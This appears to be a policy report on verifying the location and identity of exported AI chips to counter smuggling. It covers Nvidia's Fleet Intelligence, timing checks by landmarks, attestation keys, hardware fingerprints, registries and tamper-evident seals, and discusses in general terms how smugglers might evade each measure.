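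The tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. Nvidia says its functions include an inventory of the customer's chips, health alerts and a cryptographic check of each chip's integrity. According to TechSpot, the dashboard also shows the chips' locations by site.

Nvidia's public position on smuggling has changed. Transformer quotes Jensen Huang saying in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On November 30, 2026, shortly before he testified to Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion". Nvidia describes the software as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and says it will continue to inspect customers'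 sites after delivery.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the location estimate combines communication delays with other technical data from the servers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. This requirement matters because smugglers are unlikely to adopt the software voluntarily. Honest sellers may not mind it much. An executive at an American server company with customers in Malaysia said in an interview for Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) that he would gladly adopt the tool if it helped them get approval for chips.

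Large gaps remain. Fleet Intelligence covers over 100,000 data-centre GPUs, the same order of magnitude as the number Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. The announcement does not extend the requirement to distributors and resellers.

Older chips get a weaker check. Nvidia's installation guide says the tool's attestation works only on Blackwell and newer chips. The software also runs on the previous generation, Hopper, but without attestation. The H100 and H200 are Hopper chips, and prosecutors say both were among those diverted in the Super Micro case. The H100 prototype suggests that this limit is probably more in Nvidia's software than in the chips. Nvidia's announcement also doesn't say how accurate the location estimates are, how often they wrongly flag an honest customer, or whether they have exposed any diverted chips.

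### What a landmark network would cost

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware, the software built into the chip, would cost under $1 million, and that the landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. According to Transformer, the annual estimate is based on 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each.

The original IAPS estimate was much lower. It assumed at most several dozen landmarks, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, and put the whole scheme at under $1 million for several years. IAPS calls the server prices extremely tentative. The later estimate assumes more landmarks and a higher price for each.

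Even the highest figure, $12.5 million, is small for this industry. It would buy about 55 servers at the average price in the failed Thai order. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) suggests that the network could be smaller if it concentrated on countries with a high smuggling risk, and that the operators could rent servers from cloud companies. These figures do not include the cost of investigators to follow up failed checks. AI Frontiers warns that BIS is badly underfunded and might struggle to act on the results.

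Estimates of the time needed differ more. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months, and Avellar and Grunewald list the method among those possible within about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates its feasibility as high but estimates two to four years. The shorter estimates assume that existing chips need only a software update. The method would also require setting up landmarks, measuring local networks and finding out how often chips at their declared locations fail the check.

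### Objections that leave a chip unverified

Many of the published objections describe ways to make a chip fail the check. None of these would make a chip in China appear to be in Singapore, but they could make it hard to distinguish from legitimate chips that also failed.

An owner can delay a chip's replies to make the area where it could be much larger. AI Frontiers answers that this area would be suspiciously large, perhaps the whole globe. IAPS proposes a hard time limit. If a chip replies too slowly, the regulator treats it as possibly being in a restricted country. This is a good answer as long as chips with honest owners usually meet the limit, which again depends on having landmarks nearby.

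*Chips in transit or storage.* Avellar and Grunewald say that the method gives little visibility between export and installation, while chips are switched off, and would not detect a diversion on the way. This gap is serious because smugglers often divert chips before installation. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes requiring owners to report events such as a chip's resale or retirement, but a dishonest owner can file a false report. A deadline for the first reply would help more by limiting how long a buyer could claim that the chips were still in their boxes, though it would not prevent the diversion.

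The owner can refuse to respond by blocking the landmark's messages or never installing the software. Silence alone does not prove anything, since a firewall can block the messages by default. The published answer is to penalize the refusal, for example by sanctioning the owner or having the chip slow down when it fails its checks. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* advises against slowing chips down until there is thorough evidence that the system is accurate and secure. Sanctions work only if there is still an owner to punish, and Grunewald told Transformer that the shell companies involved in smuggling disappear.

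A list of unverified chips is more useful the fewer honest chips it contains. Suppose again that a regulator checks 10,000 chips, that smugglers have diverted 200 of them, and that all 200 fail. If 5% of the honest chips also fail, the list has 690 chips and 29% of them are diverted. If half of the honest chips fail, as Brass and Aarne feared under the vacuum limit, the list has 5,100 chips and only 4% are diverted. The detection rate is 100% in both cases, but investigators could work through the first list far more easily.

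Repeated checks would make the list more useful. A chip that passed every week for a year and then stopped replying is more suspicious than one on a connection that has always been slow. IAPS recommends comparing results with a central registry of where each chip should be. If a group of chips from one buyer all failed at once, that would also stand out and give the regulator a good reason to visit, although the chips might have been moved long before.

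### Objections that could hide a chip

A few objections are more serious because they describe ways a chip could falsely pass the check. One is that someone might steal or copy the chip's signing key. Because of this risk, Tee and Happel look for a way to identify the chip from the hardware itself. The other objections concern the timing measurement.

*Faster private links.* Companies can lease dark fibre, which is optical cable that is installed but unused. A private line can be faster than the public internet, so a chip on one may look closer than it is if the regulator converts delay into distance using ordinary internet traffic. IAPS takes this problem seriously and notes that the research literature mostly assumes it doesn't arise. Nobody had worked out how much time an adversary could save in practice.

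Physical limits make it hard for smugglers to hide a chip by using faster links. Even through a perfectly straight fibre, a signal between Osaka and Shanghai would take nearly 7 milliseconds each way, more than the 4.665 milliseconds that cleared the Tokyo chip in the IAPS example. Radio and laser links can in theory be faster than fibre, but IAPS doubts that they would save enough time after the signal is converted from one medium to another, and no link can carry a signal faster than light travels in a vacuum. Faster links could therefore hide a chip if the regulator used a curve fitted to ordinary traffic, or if the restricted country were very close to the landmark, but they could not make a chip in Hong Kong answer a Singapore landmark in 2 milliseconds.

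Timing is hard to use near borders. To rule out a place 100 km away, a landmark must receive a reply in under about 0.7 milliseconds, which leaves hardly any time for the chip to sign the challenge. It might be more practical to treat timing as inconclusive at sites near borders and rely on inspections.

*Compromised landmarks.* A landmark that reports false times could clear a chip anywhere in the world. IAPS cites an experiment by Jiang and colleagues in which manipulating a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated location by about 700 km. Operators can reduce the risk by keeping landmarks out of countries whose governments might tamper with them, and by running only the necessary programs on them. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* also recommends the method of Sheng and colleagues, which it says stays accurate when a fraction of the landmarks are compromised. The method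 works only if several landmarks measure the same chip, so a cheaper plan with one landmark per city gives up most of this protection.

Landmarks can also be wrong by accident. In the B200 run by Alpay and Alpay, one of the 169 measuring devices reported a time that was physically impossible for its registered location. The researchers could discard it because it conflicted with the measurements from the other 168.

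IAPS accepts that timing will not always locate chips reliably when the owner is sophisticated and determined. It expects the method to deter smugglers who want to stay unnoticed, since they would have to produce plausible results every time. It also expects the method to raise costs for governments that do not mind getting caught. These expectations seem reasonable for chips far from a restricted border, but no published trial has tested them. The method also requires whoever runs the landmarks to be honest. Nvidia, which sells the chips, also runs the servers that Fleet Intelligence uses to measure their location.

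## Proving which chip replied: stored keys and hardware fingerprints

A fast reply shows only that some device near the landmark answered, and any ordinary computer in the same city could do that. Tee and Happel point out that a smuggler could move the real chip abroad and leave a decoy to answer for it. Timing therefore can't locate the registered chip without proof that the reply came from it. IAPS found that the vast majority of published schemes pair the distance bound with a cryptographic proof of identity.

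Nvidia's recent data-centre chips hold a secret key for proving which chip replied, and such keys are already in commercial use. Researchers are also testing hardware fingerprints, which are measurable patterns that manufacturing variation leaves in each chip, but so far only in small experiments.

### How a stored key identifies a chip

A digital signature depends on two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The chip signs with the private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the public key but cannot use that key to sign. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular owner.

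Nvidia built these features into its chips for confidential computing, which lets customers run sensitive work on rented machines without exposing their data to whoever operates them. The company has published few details. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, reconstructed the process for the H100 from scattered documents, patents and their own experiments:

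1. At the factory, Nvidia burns a unique identity key into the chip and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the chip starts up, it derives a second key for signing reports, and the identity key signs a certificate for this second key.
3. The verifier (whoever is checking the chip) collects a chain of five certificates that leads from the second key up to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, so that compromised software on the server cannot supply a false one.
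4. The verifier checks every signature in the chain and asks an Nvidia online service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
5. The chip sends a signed report containing 64 measurements of its firmware and settings, and the verifier compares them with reference values that Nvidia publishes.

Intel (2026) runs a service that does these checks, and its documentation includes a sample result for two Blackwell chips, each with its own identifier. The result shows that the report contains the verifier's fresh challenge, that the signature is valid and that the certificates are in good standing. One request can cover up to eight chips, enough for a typical server. The result does not include a location, which has to come from the timing.

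Intel's service accepts the H100 as well as the B200. That is further evidence that Nvidia could extend Fleet Intelligence's attestation to older chips.

### What attestation adds to a serial number

Anyone who can read a printed serial number can copy it, but a chip's private key never appears on the outside, and each signature it produces is valid for only one challenge. The report also identifies the chip's model and firmware, so putting an H200's sticker on a cheaper Nvidia chip would not disguise it.

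Avellar and Grunewald accept that smugglers may be able to forge the serial numbers on chips and racks. They suggest checking serial numbers first, then confirming with attestation of a powered-on chip, which takes more time and resources. An inspector in a warehouse could read the stickers on hundreds of boxes and then pick some servers to plug in.

A stored key identifies a particular chip only if someone has recorded which serial number the key belongs to. Without that record, the inspector can tell that the chip is a genuine H200 but not whether it is one of the H200s on the export licence.

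### What Nvidia promises

NVIDIA's product page *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises attestation rooted in the hardware for its Hopper, Blackwell and newer Rubin chips. In the company's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) list software attacks and "basic physical attacks", such as tapping the connections between the chip and the rest of the server, among the threats that the design is meant to resist. They list "sophisticated physical attacks" and "denial of service attacks" as out of scope.

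Both exclusions make sense for the product's original purpose, which is to stop a dishonest cloud administrator from reading the data of a customer who rents a machine. Gu and colleagues report that the design leaves out advanced physical attacks on the chip package because its makers consider them highly impractical. An operator who switches the machine off harms the customer but does not get to read the data.

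In location checks, the suspect is the chip's owner, who has unlimited time to tamper with it in private. He can also avoid a check most easily by switching the chip off or refusing to answer. Nvidia makes no promise about either of these threats, the two that matter most here. The keys may still be hard to extract, but a regulator cannot cite Nvidia's documentation as assurance that they are safe from a well-equipped owner.

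*Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, by the advocacy group ASF and GeoComply, a company that sells location checks, goes further than Nvidia and calls the chip's private key "unextractable". But researchers have shown that physical access can defeat some hardware attestation, and Tee and Happel think an adversary with such access could extract Nvidia's keys. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, says the gap between commercial attestation and a version that could resist such states is "substantial but is narrowing".

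IAPS groups adversaries by how much they will spend and how much they mind getting caught. International shell companies fall in the middle group, which will spend substantial sums but wants to stay hidden. IAPS says that checks on this group need "exceptionally secure" hardware or software. Many chip smugglers seem to belong to this group. By that standard, the protection described in Nvidia's documentation is not enough on its own, which is one reason researchers have proposed enclosures that protect the keys.

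### What an extracted key would mean

If someone extracted a chip's key, a valid signature would show the registry only that the sender held the key, not that the chip had replied. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls protecting this key the main security issue for location checks that rely on the chip.

Because each chip has its own key, stealing one key compromises only that chip's record. At the average price in the failed Thai order, the $510 million batch in the Super Micro case would be about 2,200 servers, or roughly 18,000 chips at eight per server. Hiding the whole batch this way would take roughly 18,000 separate key extractions, whereas one would be enough if all chips of the same model shared a key.

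Once a regulator knew that a key had leaked, Nvidia could also revoke that chip's certificate without affecting any other customer, because each chip has its own key. In Intel's sample result, the chips' certificates expire at the end of the year 9999, so revocation is in practice the only way to retire a compromised identity, and it depends on someone noticing the compromise.

### Fingerprinting 24 H200 chips

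Tee and Happel propose running a test on each chip before sale and recording the results. After export, a landmark would have the chip repeat the test, then check the result against the record and the reply time against the distance.

One fingerprinting test makes the chip's processing units race to increase a shared counter. Small manufacturing differences affect which unit gets there first, and the sequence of results forms the fingerprint. Anyone who had seen a fixed fingerprint could repeat it, just as they could a printed number, so the test takes a seed, a number that changes which parts of the chip race and when. Each seed should produce a different fingerprint on each chip.

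Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s through a cloud marketplace and ran the test 10 times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. For every chip and seed, they used eight runs as the registered record and kept two for verification. They then matched each verification run to the most similar registered fingerprint with the same seed, repeated this for the different ways of splitting the runs, and combined the results:

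| Verification method | Correct chip identified | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| Better match of two runs | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

The single-run result amounts to about six mistakes in 480 attempts. Fingerprints from the same chip were usually similar but occasionally varied a lot, and the second run compensated for those cases. In a separate test of eight chips with 16 seeds each, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

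This is a strong result for a first attempt, especially as all the chips were the same model, but 24 chips is a tiny sample. The confidence intervals measure random variation among runs on these chips, so they are little help in judging whether two chips in a fleet of 100,000 might look alike. Tee and Happel expect larger fleets to need more measurements per chip.

The experiment also always chose the nearest of the 24 registered chips, so a chip from outside the group would have matched one of them too. A regulator would have to set a cutoff for how close a match must be, and the detection and false-alarm rates would both depend on it. The experiment did not measure either rate.

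Nobody yet knows whether a chip's fingerprint survives shipping, repeated restarts, changes in temperature and years of use. If it drifted, honest owners' chips would start to fail the test. Tee and Happel suggest correcting for the drift or recording fingerprints under a range of conditions. The internal workings of Nvidia's chips are not public, so Tee and Happel developed the test by trial and error, and it is hard to predict what might disturb the fingerprint.

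*Adversarial testing.* The method is secure only if nobody can work out a chip's fingerprint quickly enough without having the chip. Tee and Happel have not established this and say doing so would probably take several rounds of trying to break the method and then improving it. They suggest developing many different tests, so that an adversary who defeated the known ones would still have to worry about new ones.

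The test is also slow. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and at 150 km per millisecond that would only place the chip within 435,000 km, which rules out nowhere on Earth. The landmark would have to subtract the expected running time. If the running time varied by just 1%, or 29 milliseconds, the distance limit would be uncertain by about 4,350 km, more than the distance from Singapore to Hong Kong. Keeping the uncertainty to 300 km would require predicting the running time to within 2 milliseconds, less than one part in a thousand. Tee and Happel recognize that an inconsistent running time could hide a move, as could an adversary who ran the test faster than expected, but they do not report how much the time varies.

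The method may therefore be useful for on-site inspections sooner than for location checks by landmarks. An inspector standing next to the server already knows where it is and can easily wait three seconds.

Chips already abroad left the factory without registered fingerprints, so their first measurement would have to take place on the owner's premises, and smuggled chips would never be measured.

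### Topology certificates

Alpay and Alpay, whose location measurements put a rented B200 within 44 km of its data centre, also tested a hardware fingerprint. Their program times how long each of a chip's processing units takes to read from different regions of memory. These delays depend on the chip's physical layout and together form a map. A "topology certificate" summarises the map and the location measurements in a compact, tamper-evident form that a verifier can check without a GPU. The method needs no special access to the machine and no key from Nvidia.

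The study used five rented GPUs: a V100, an H200 and three Blackwell chips. The main stability test ran for six hours on one of the Blackwell chips, an RTX 5090 consumer graphics card. The program took 358 snapshots while the card ran at full load. The typical reading varied by 0.09 clock cycles, about 0.025% of the average delay, and every snapshot's map had a correlation of more than 0.999 with the first. This is better evidence of short-term stability than the 24-chip experiment offers, but it concerns a different test, and six hours is short compared with the years a data-centre chip spends in service.

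Alpay and Alpay then compared the RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card. A simple classifier correctly identified which card each of their 358 processing units belonged to, after the researchers had removed differences in the units' overall speed. But they tested only two cards, which are different products with different numbers of processing units, so the result does not show that the method can tell two H200s apart. The researchers acknowledge this and rely on earlier work by others for that claim.

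The program can also identify a chip's model from the structure of its memory. The V100's memory behaved as one block, the H200's as two halves and the B200's as two joined pieces of silicon. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes another fingerprint, based on tiny rounding differences in calculations. It distinguishes GPU models but, by design, not chips of the same model. Such tests could expose a cheaper chip passed off as an H200, but a registry must also distinguish one H200 from another.

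| | Tee and Happel | Alpay and Alpay |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the identity test | 24 H200s | 2 Blackwell cards |
| What the test told apart | Individual chips of one model | Two different products |
| Accuracy | 98.8% with one run, 100% with two | 100% |
| Evidence of stability | 10 runs per chip and seed | Six hours on one card |
| Attempts to forge a fingerprint | None | None |

Alpay and Alpay consider Nvidia's attestation stronger than their own method on chips that support it. They present their method as a substitute on GPUs that lack attestation, and note that it cannot stop an owner from refusing to run the program.

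### What a registry could notice

Keys and fingerprints are more useful when a central registry compares replies over time. The registry that IAPS recommends could hold each chip's identifier, buyer and expected location. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that chip producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer, followed by random audits.

The US government does not have such a record. According to Avellar and Grunewald, licence applications and export filings show the Bureau of Industry and Security cumulative shipments but not each site's current inventory. Only certain approved data centres must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. A complete registry would also need the cooperation of foreign governments and of companies that re-export the chips. Ansari expects registries to be feasible in the near term, partly because fewer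 than two dozen factories worldwide could make the relevant generations of chip in 2023.

If a chip answers from within 300 km of Singapore at noon and the same identity answers from within 300 km of Seoul an hour later, either someone has copied the key or the system has made a mistake. The cities are about 4,700 km apart, too far for an aircraft to have carried the chip between them in that time. Medicine regulators similarly look for serial numbers that belong to a single pack but turn up twice.

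A duplicate key is strong evidence of a problem, but it does not show which reply is false. Revoking the certificate at once could punish the honest owner of the real chip. A hardware fingerprint recorded at the factory might help, since only the genuine chip should match it. The registry can detect a duplicate only if both copies report to it, so finding none is weak evidence that no one has copied a key.

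Some chips that stop reporting will have broken down. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 chips would need around 45 replacements a year, few enough for owners to explain one by one. If a whole group of one buyer's chips stopped reporting at once, breakdowns could not explain it, although a network fault or a move to a new building might.

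IAPS compares location verification to the registers that mobile networks use to refuse service to stolen phones. Each phone has a unique number, which the network checks against a blocklist when the phone connects. A phone is of little use without a network, so its holder can't avoid the check. But an AI chip can keep working without ever contacting a landmark, and a registry can then only show that the chip is missing.

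### Relabelling, decoys and insiders

The three frauds test keys and fingerprints in different ways:

| Fraud | Printed serial number | Stored key | Hardware fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Defeated by a copied sticker | Strong while the key stays secret | Promising, but tested on few chips |
| Decoy that does not work | May pass if the label is right | Cannot reply | Cannot reply |
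| Working decoy of a cheaper model | May pass if the label is right | Certificate gives the true model | Can show the wrong model |
| Insider at the factory | No protection | Little protection | Some, if a separate body keeps the records |
| Insider at the registry | No protection | Little protection | Little protection |

The first three rows apply only if someone switches the chip on and requests a reply. The alleged Super Micro replicas would have failed that test.

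Insiders are harder to guard against because a verifier has to trust whoever set up the identities. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, which covers secure chips in general, reports that as many as 10 parties may have access to a chip before it is in use. The service that later attests the chip relies on a database of public keys collected during manufacture. If an insider added a false key to that database, it would pass later checks. A leak of one of the keys Nvidia uses to sign other certificates would be worse than the loss of any single chip's key, because it could make false identities look authentic.

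Nvidia also controls most of the system. It issues the identities, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation service. Even when Intel's local software checks an Nvidia chip, it depends on Nvidia for the reference values and the certificate status. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a conference paper, describes the technology as proprietary and difficult to inspect.

Fingerprints could reduce this dependence on Nvidia. The tests run as ordinary software, so an independent body could record fingerprints before the chips left the factory and keep the results itself. An insider at Nvidia would then have to corrupt two sets of records held by different organizations. Recording fingerprints would add a production step for every chip, and would be worth doing only if they prove stable.

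Neither technology can verify the rest of a registry entry. A chip might sign a genuine reply from Malaysia while the registry listed the wrong owner, and an employee could falsely mark missing chips as scrapped so that nobody looked for them. Ansari mentions a proposal to keep the registry on a blockchain, a shared ledger on which later changes are hard to hide. That would help catch someone who altered an old entry, but not someone who entered false information from the start. Random audits could find such false entries, as long as the auditors do not report to the people who made the entries.

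## Seals and tamper-resistant enclosures

A stored key is good evidence of a chip's identity only while the key stays secret. Seals could show an inspector that someone has been inside the server. Enclosures could make getting inside harder, or destroy the secrets when someone tries. Nuclear inspectors have relied on seals since the 1960s, and a US government laboratory has tested hundreds of them. Enclosures for AI chips are still mostly proposals.

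### Evidence, resistance and response

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) defines three often-confused terms. Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply but does not prevent it. Tamper-resistant hardware makes an attack too expensive for some attackers but not all. Tamper-respondent hardware reacts to an attack, for example by deleting its keys when someone opens the case.

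The US government's FIPS 140 standard for cryptographic hardware combines these properties in four levels:

| Level | Physical protection required | Property |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary commercial-grade components | None |
| 2 | Seals, coatings or locks that show signs of a break-in | Evidence |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, and circuits that erase keys when someone opens a cover | Resistance and some response |
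| 4 | Circuits that detect penetration from any direction and erase the keys at once | Full response |

Today's AI servers seem to offer only about as much protection as the lower two levels require. Nvidia's stored keys have some resistance to tampering, though the company does not vouch for them against sophisticated attacks. Many servers also have a switch that records when someone lifts the lid, but that record goes to the owner. No AI server on sale is publicly known to have an enclosure that erases its keys when opened.

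### How nuclear inspectors use seals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its inspectors cannot watch every container, so they seal containers, hatches and their own equipment and come back months or years later. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*, a manual from 2011, warns that these seals give no physical protection and only provide evidence of tampering.

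The traditional seal is a small copper and brass cap that closes over the ends of a wire loop:

1. Before fitting the seal, inspectors record its number and the unique pattern of scratches and solder smears inside the cap.
2. The inspector passes the wire through the container's closure and snaps the cap shut.
3. On a later visit, the inspector examines the container and the wire, cuts the wire, fits a new seal and takes the old one back to the agency's headquarters in Vienna.
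4. Staff there compare the marks inside the cap with the recorded images.

The number on the cap would be easy to copy, so inspectors identify it mainly by its random marks. They also have to examine the container and the wire, because someone could get in through the side of the box without touching the cap.

The IAEA verified 27,900 seals of all kinds in 2021 and 26,000 in 2023. It made 3,136 field verifications in 2023, so it verified about eight seals per field verification. Putting one seal on each of the roughly 2,200 servers in the Super Micro case's $510 million batch would have required about as many seals as the IAEA verifies in a month.

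Checking the metal caps by eye takes a lot of work, so the IAEA has developed a replacement seal made of aluminium and polycarbonate. An inspector can check it on the spot with a handheld reader, which also logs who fitted the seal, where and when. The agency planned to use the new seal more widely from 2023 and eventually retire the caps.

For material that is hard to reach, the IAEA often covers a likely diversion route with two devices that would not fail in the same way, such as a seal and a camera. The cameras take pictures often enough to catch any moving item at least twice, which shows the direction it went. The agency maintained 1,376 cameras in 2023.

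Seals and cameras support accounting, which the IAEA compares to a bank audit. Inspectors check a plant's books against the country's reports, then count, weigh and measure the nuclear material. An intact seal is evidence that the contents have not changed since the last count, so inspectors may not need to repeat the measurements. However, it does not reveal errors in that count.

### Broken seals and missing inspectors

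In the best-known cases of broken seals, Iran removed them openly. *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises*, a journal article, reports that Iran notified the IAEA in 2005 before removing the agency's seals. The IAEA's board held an emergency meeting within days. According to the article, Iran removed more seals in January 2006, this time at its Natanz uranium enrichment plant, and the board referred the case to the UN Security Council in February. The seals could not stop Iran from resuming work at those sites, but they kept it from doing so secretly.

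A seal is much less useful when inspectors cannot reach it. The IAEA has been unable to inspect the Iranian facilities affected by the war of June 2025. A year later, it said it could provide no information on the "size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium (Liechtenstein 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*). Before the war, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short step from weapons grade.

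IAEA head Rafael Grossi said the first goal of any visit would be to check whether the seals were intact and whether material was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). That check was already "long overdue" by the standards of normal practice, according to a June document for the agency's board (IAEA, 2026). In September, with inspectors still blocked and cameras disabled, the agency asked the UN to hold Iran to its obligations (CNN, 2026, *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked*).

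These cases do not give a failure rate. The agency's headline figures count the seals it verified, not how many were damaged, missing or counterfeit. A replacement seal good enough to fool the staff in Vienna would be counted as a successful verification.

### What happened when a laboratory attacked seals

The Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, spent years trying to defeat seals. The team counted a seal as defeated only if someone could remove it and reseal the item, with the same seal or a counterfeit, without the normal inspection detecting the tampering.

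*Breaking and Entering Is Their Business* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 1997) reported that a Los Alamos team had defeated all 94 seals it examined. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reported that the team had defeated 198 more. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reported that the team had by then studied 244 seals in detail and defeated all of them. The fastest successful attack on each seal took a median of 43 seconds.

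The seals ranged from cheap mechanical ones to electronic ones, and some were in use in nuclear applications. Across the 393 attacks in the 2006 results, each extra dollar of seal price added an average of only 0.3 seconds to the time an attacker needed.

These results are alarming, but a 100% defeat rate does not mean that a smuggler would succeed every time. It means that a practised specialist found at least one way past each seal. The team also proved only some of the attacks in realistic conditions:

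| How the team judged that an attack worked | Share of 393 attacks |
|---|---|
| Rigorous blind tests with the seal's users or inspectors | 7% |
| Informal tests in which users failed to detect the attack | 7% |
| Users saw a demonstration and agreed it would work | 22% |
| A briefing convinced the users | 30% |
| The team's own judgement, with no user to test against | 34% |

The first row covers 28 attacks, which are the best evidence in the study, and the last row is the weakest. The team also had an interest in concluding that conventional seals are flawed, since it had developed nearly two dozen prototypes of its own. The results are now 20 years old, and the IAEA designed its new seal long afterwards. The agency says an independent body assesses all its authorized sealing systems for vulnerabilities.

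Johnston judged that 60% of the attacks on seals had simple and cheap countermeasures, and another 27% had feasible ones that were harder or more expensive. Many of these countermeasures were changes in how people fitted and inspected the seals, but Johnston and colleagues found that users almost never adopted such changes.

Training is the obvious remedy. According to the 1997 release, the team believed that alerting security staff to likely attacks would greatly improve detection. Johnston recommended that inspectors study the weaknesses of the particular seals they use, handle samples of attacked ones and practise. This advice is sensible and comes from people with unusual experience, but nobody in this work appears to have published detection rates from before and after training.

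Researchers have run a few controlled tests of a related task, checking a list against another list or against physical objects. Sandia National Laboratories' *How to multitask when nuclear nonproliferation is on the line* describes tests that used the laboratory's own employees as stand-in inspectors. Gastelum's *Human Performance Testing for Cognitive Science-Informed Information Provision* reports that presenting information differently changed how fast people worked but had only minor effects on their accuracy. A better checklist may therefore let inspectors get through more servers without making them much better at spotting a false one.

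### Erasing the evidence instead of storing it

Johnston attributes the weakness of ordinary seals to their basic design. These seals have to record a break-in and keep that record until an inspector arrives, which gives the attacker time to hide it. His team's prototypes instead held a piece of information from the time they were fitted and erased it on tampering, so the inspector checked that the information was still there. The design also made it possible to verify that an inspector had checked the seal.

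One of the IAEA's electronic seals uses a similar principle. It sends light through a fibre loop about eight times a second and records every opening of the loop. If someone opens the seal's housing, the seal deletes the keys it needs to communicate. Its internal battery lasts around ten years and reserves enough power for the deletion.

Proposals for AI chips would place a chip, a server or a whole rack in an enclosure with sensors that detect a break-in. The hardware would then delete a key that the GPU needs to start. The owner could still open the server, but the GPU would no longer work. Some commercial hardware security modules, which guard cryptographic keys, already erase their keys when they detect tampering.

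Much of the existing research on these methods concerns smart cards and other low-power electronics. AI chips are harder to enclose because they draw hundreds of watts, and the enclosure must let the heat out without leaving a gap in the barrier. The sensors also need power during shipping and storage, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest backup batteries or continuous power in transit. Another option is an enclosure whose manufacturing variations generate a cryptographic key, so that damaging the enclosure makes the key unrecoverable even with the power off.

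A different proposal would bind chips to their boards: the components would compare identifiers and would not work in a new combination. O'Gara and colleagues raise it partly because of reports in 2023 that assembly lines were rebuilding consumer graphics cards for AI data centres. Pairing would thwart a smuggler who moved chips from a sealed server into another one, but not one who moved the whole server.

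*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses a separate secure processor that would sit beside the AI chip and enforce rules on it, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The report estimated in November 2024 that one version could probably be ready in under two years, including testing, and that owners could then add it to existing chips. By its assessment, the vast majority of the approaches it covered, for chips and for other kinds of verification, would need years of research.

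None of these ideas has had much public testing. O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had not extensively tested existing protections on high-performance AI chips, and that doing so might be difficult without the chip designers' cooperation. O'Gara and colleagues give no price, but they think the extra cost might be a small percentage because the chips are already so expensive. That is plausible for the parts, but it leaves out the cost of running the system.

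False alerts could be a large part of that cost. If an owner has 10,000 chips in 1,250 sealed servers and 1% of the enclosures wrongly detect tampering each year, false alerts would disable 12 or 13 servers a year. Destroying those servers would cost nearly $3 million a year at the average price in the failed Thai order. Deleting a key that the manufacturer could restore would be much cheaper, but the manufacturer would need a way to tell honest requests to restore it from dishonest ones.

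Repairs cause a similar problem for ordinary seals. The same owner would have to replace about 45 faulty chips each year, and each replacement could legitimately require breaking a server's seal. Unless an authorized person attends every repair, inspectors will get used to seeing broken seals.

### What seals could do about chip smuggling

An intact seal on one server is no evidence about the server next to it, or about a chip removed before sealing. Someone trustworthy would have to attach the seal when the right chips are known to be inside, most likely at the factory, and record which seal went on which server. The seal is then useful only if a person or device checks it against that record and can recognize a fake or damaged seal.

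Under those conditions a seal would make relabelling harder, though how much harder depends on its quality. Someone can move a serial-number sticker from one box to another, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case, but a good seal has a random pattern and shows damage if removed. The IAEA's adhesive seal deforms when someone peels it off, yet the agency uses it for no more than 24 hours at a time.

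Seals would also help against decoys, because a smuggler would have to leave behind a convincing seal as well as a convincing server. Seals may be most useful for servers in storage, which timed checks cannot reach. An inspector could check the seals on a few hundred boxes and open only the doubtful ones. But a passive seal reveals a theft only at the next visit, which in the Super Micro case would have been months too late. Electronic seals that can be read remotely, like those the IAEA uses, would shorten the delay, but nobody appears to have published a trial of them on AI servers.

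The Security Council could respond after Iran broke its seals because Iran was still there to be held responsible, but a shell company that breaks a seal may have dissolved by the time anyone notices.

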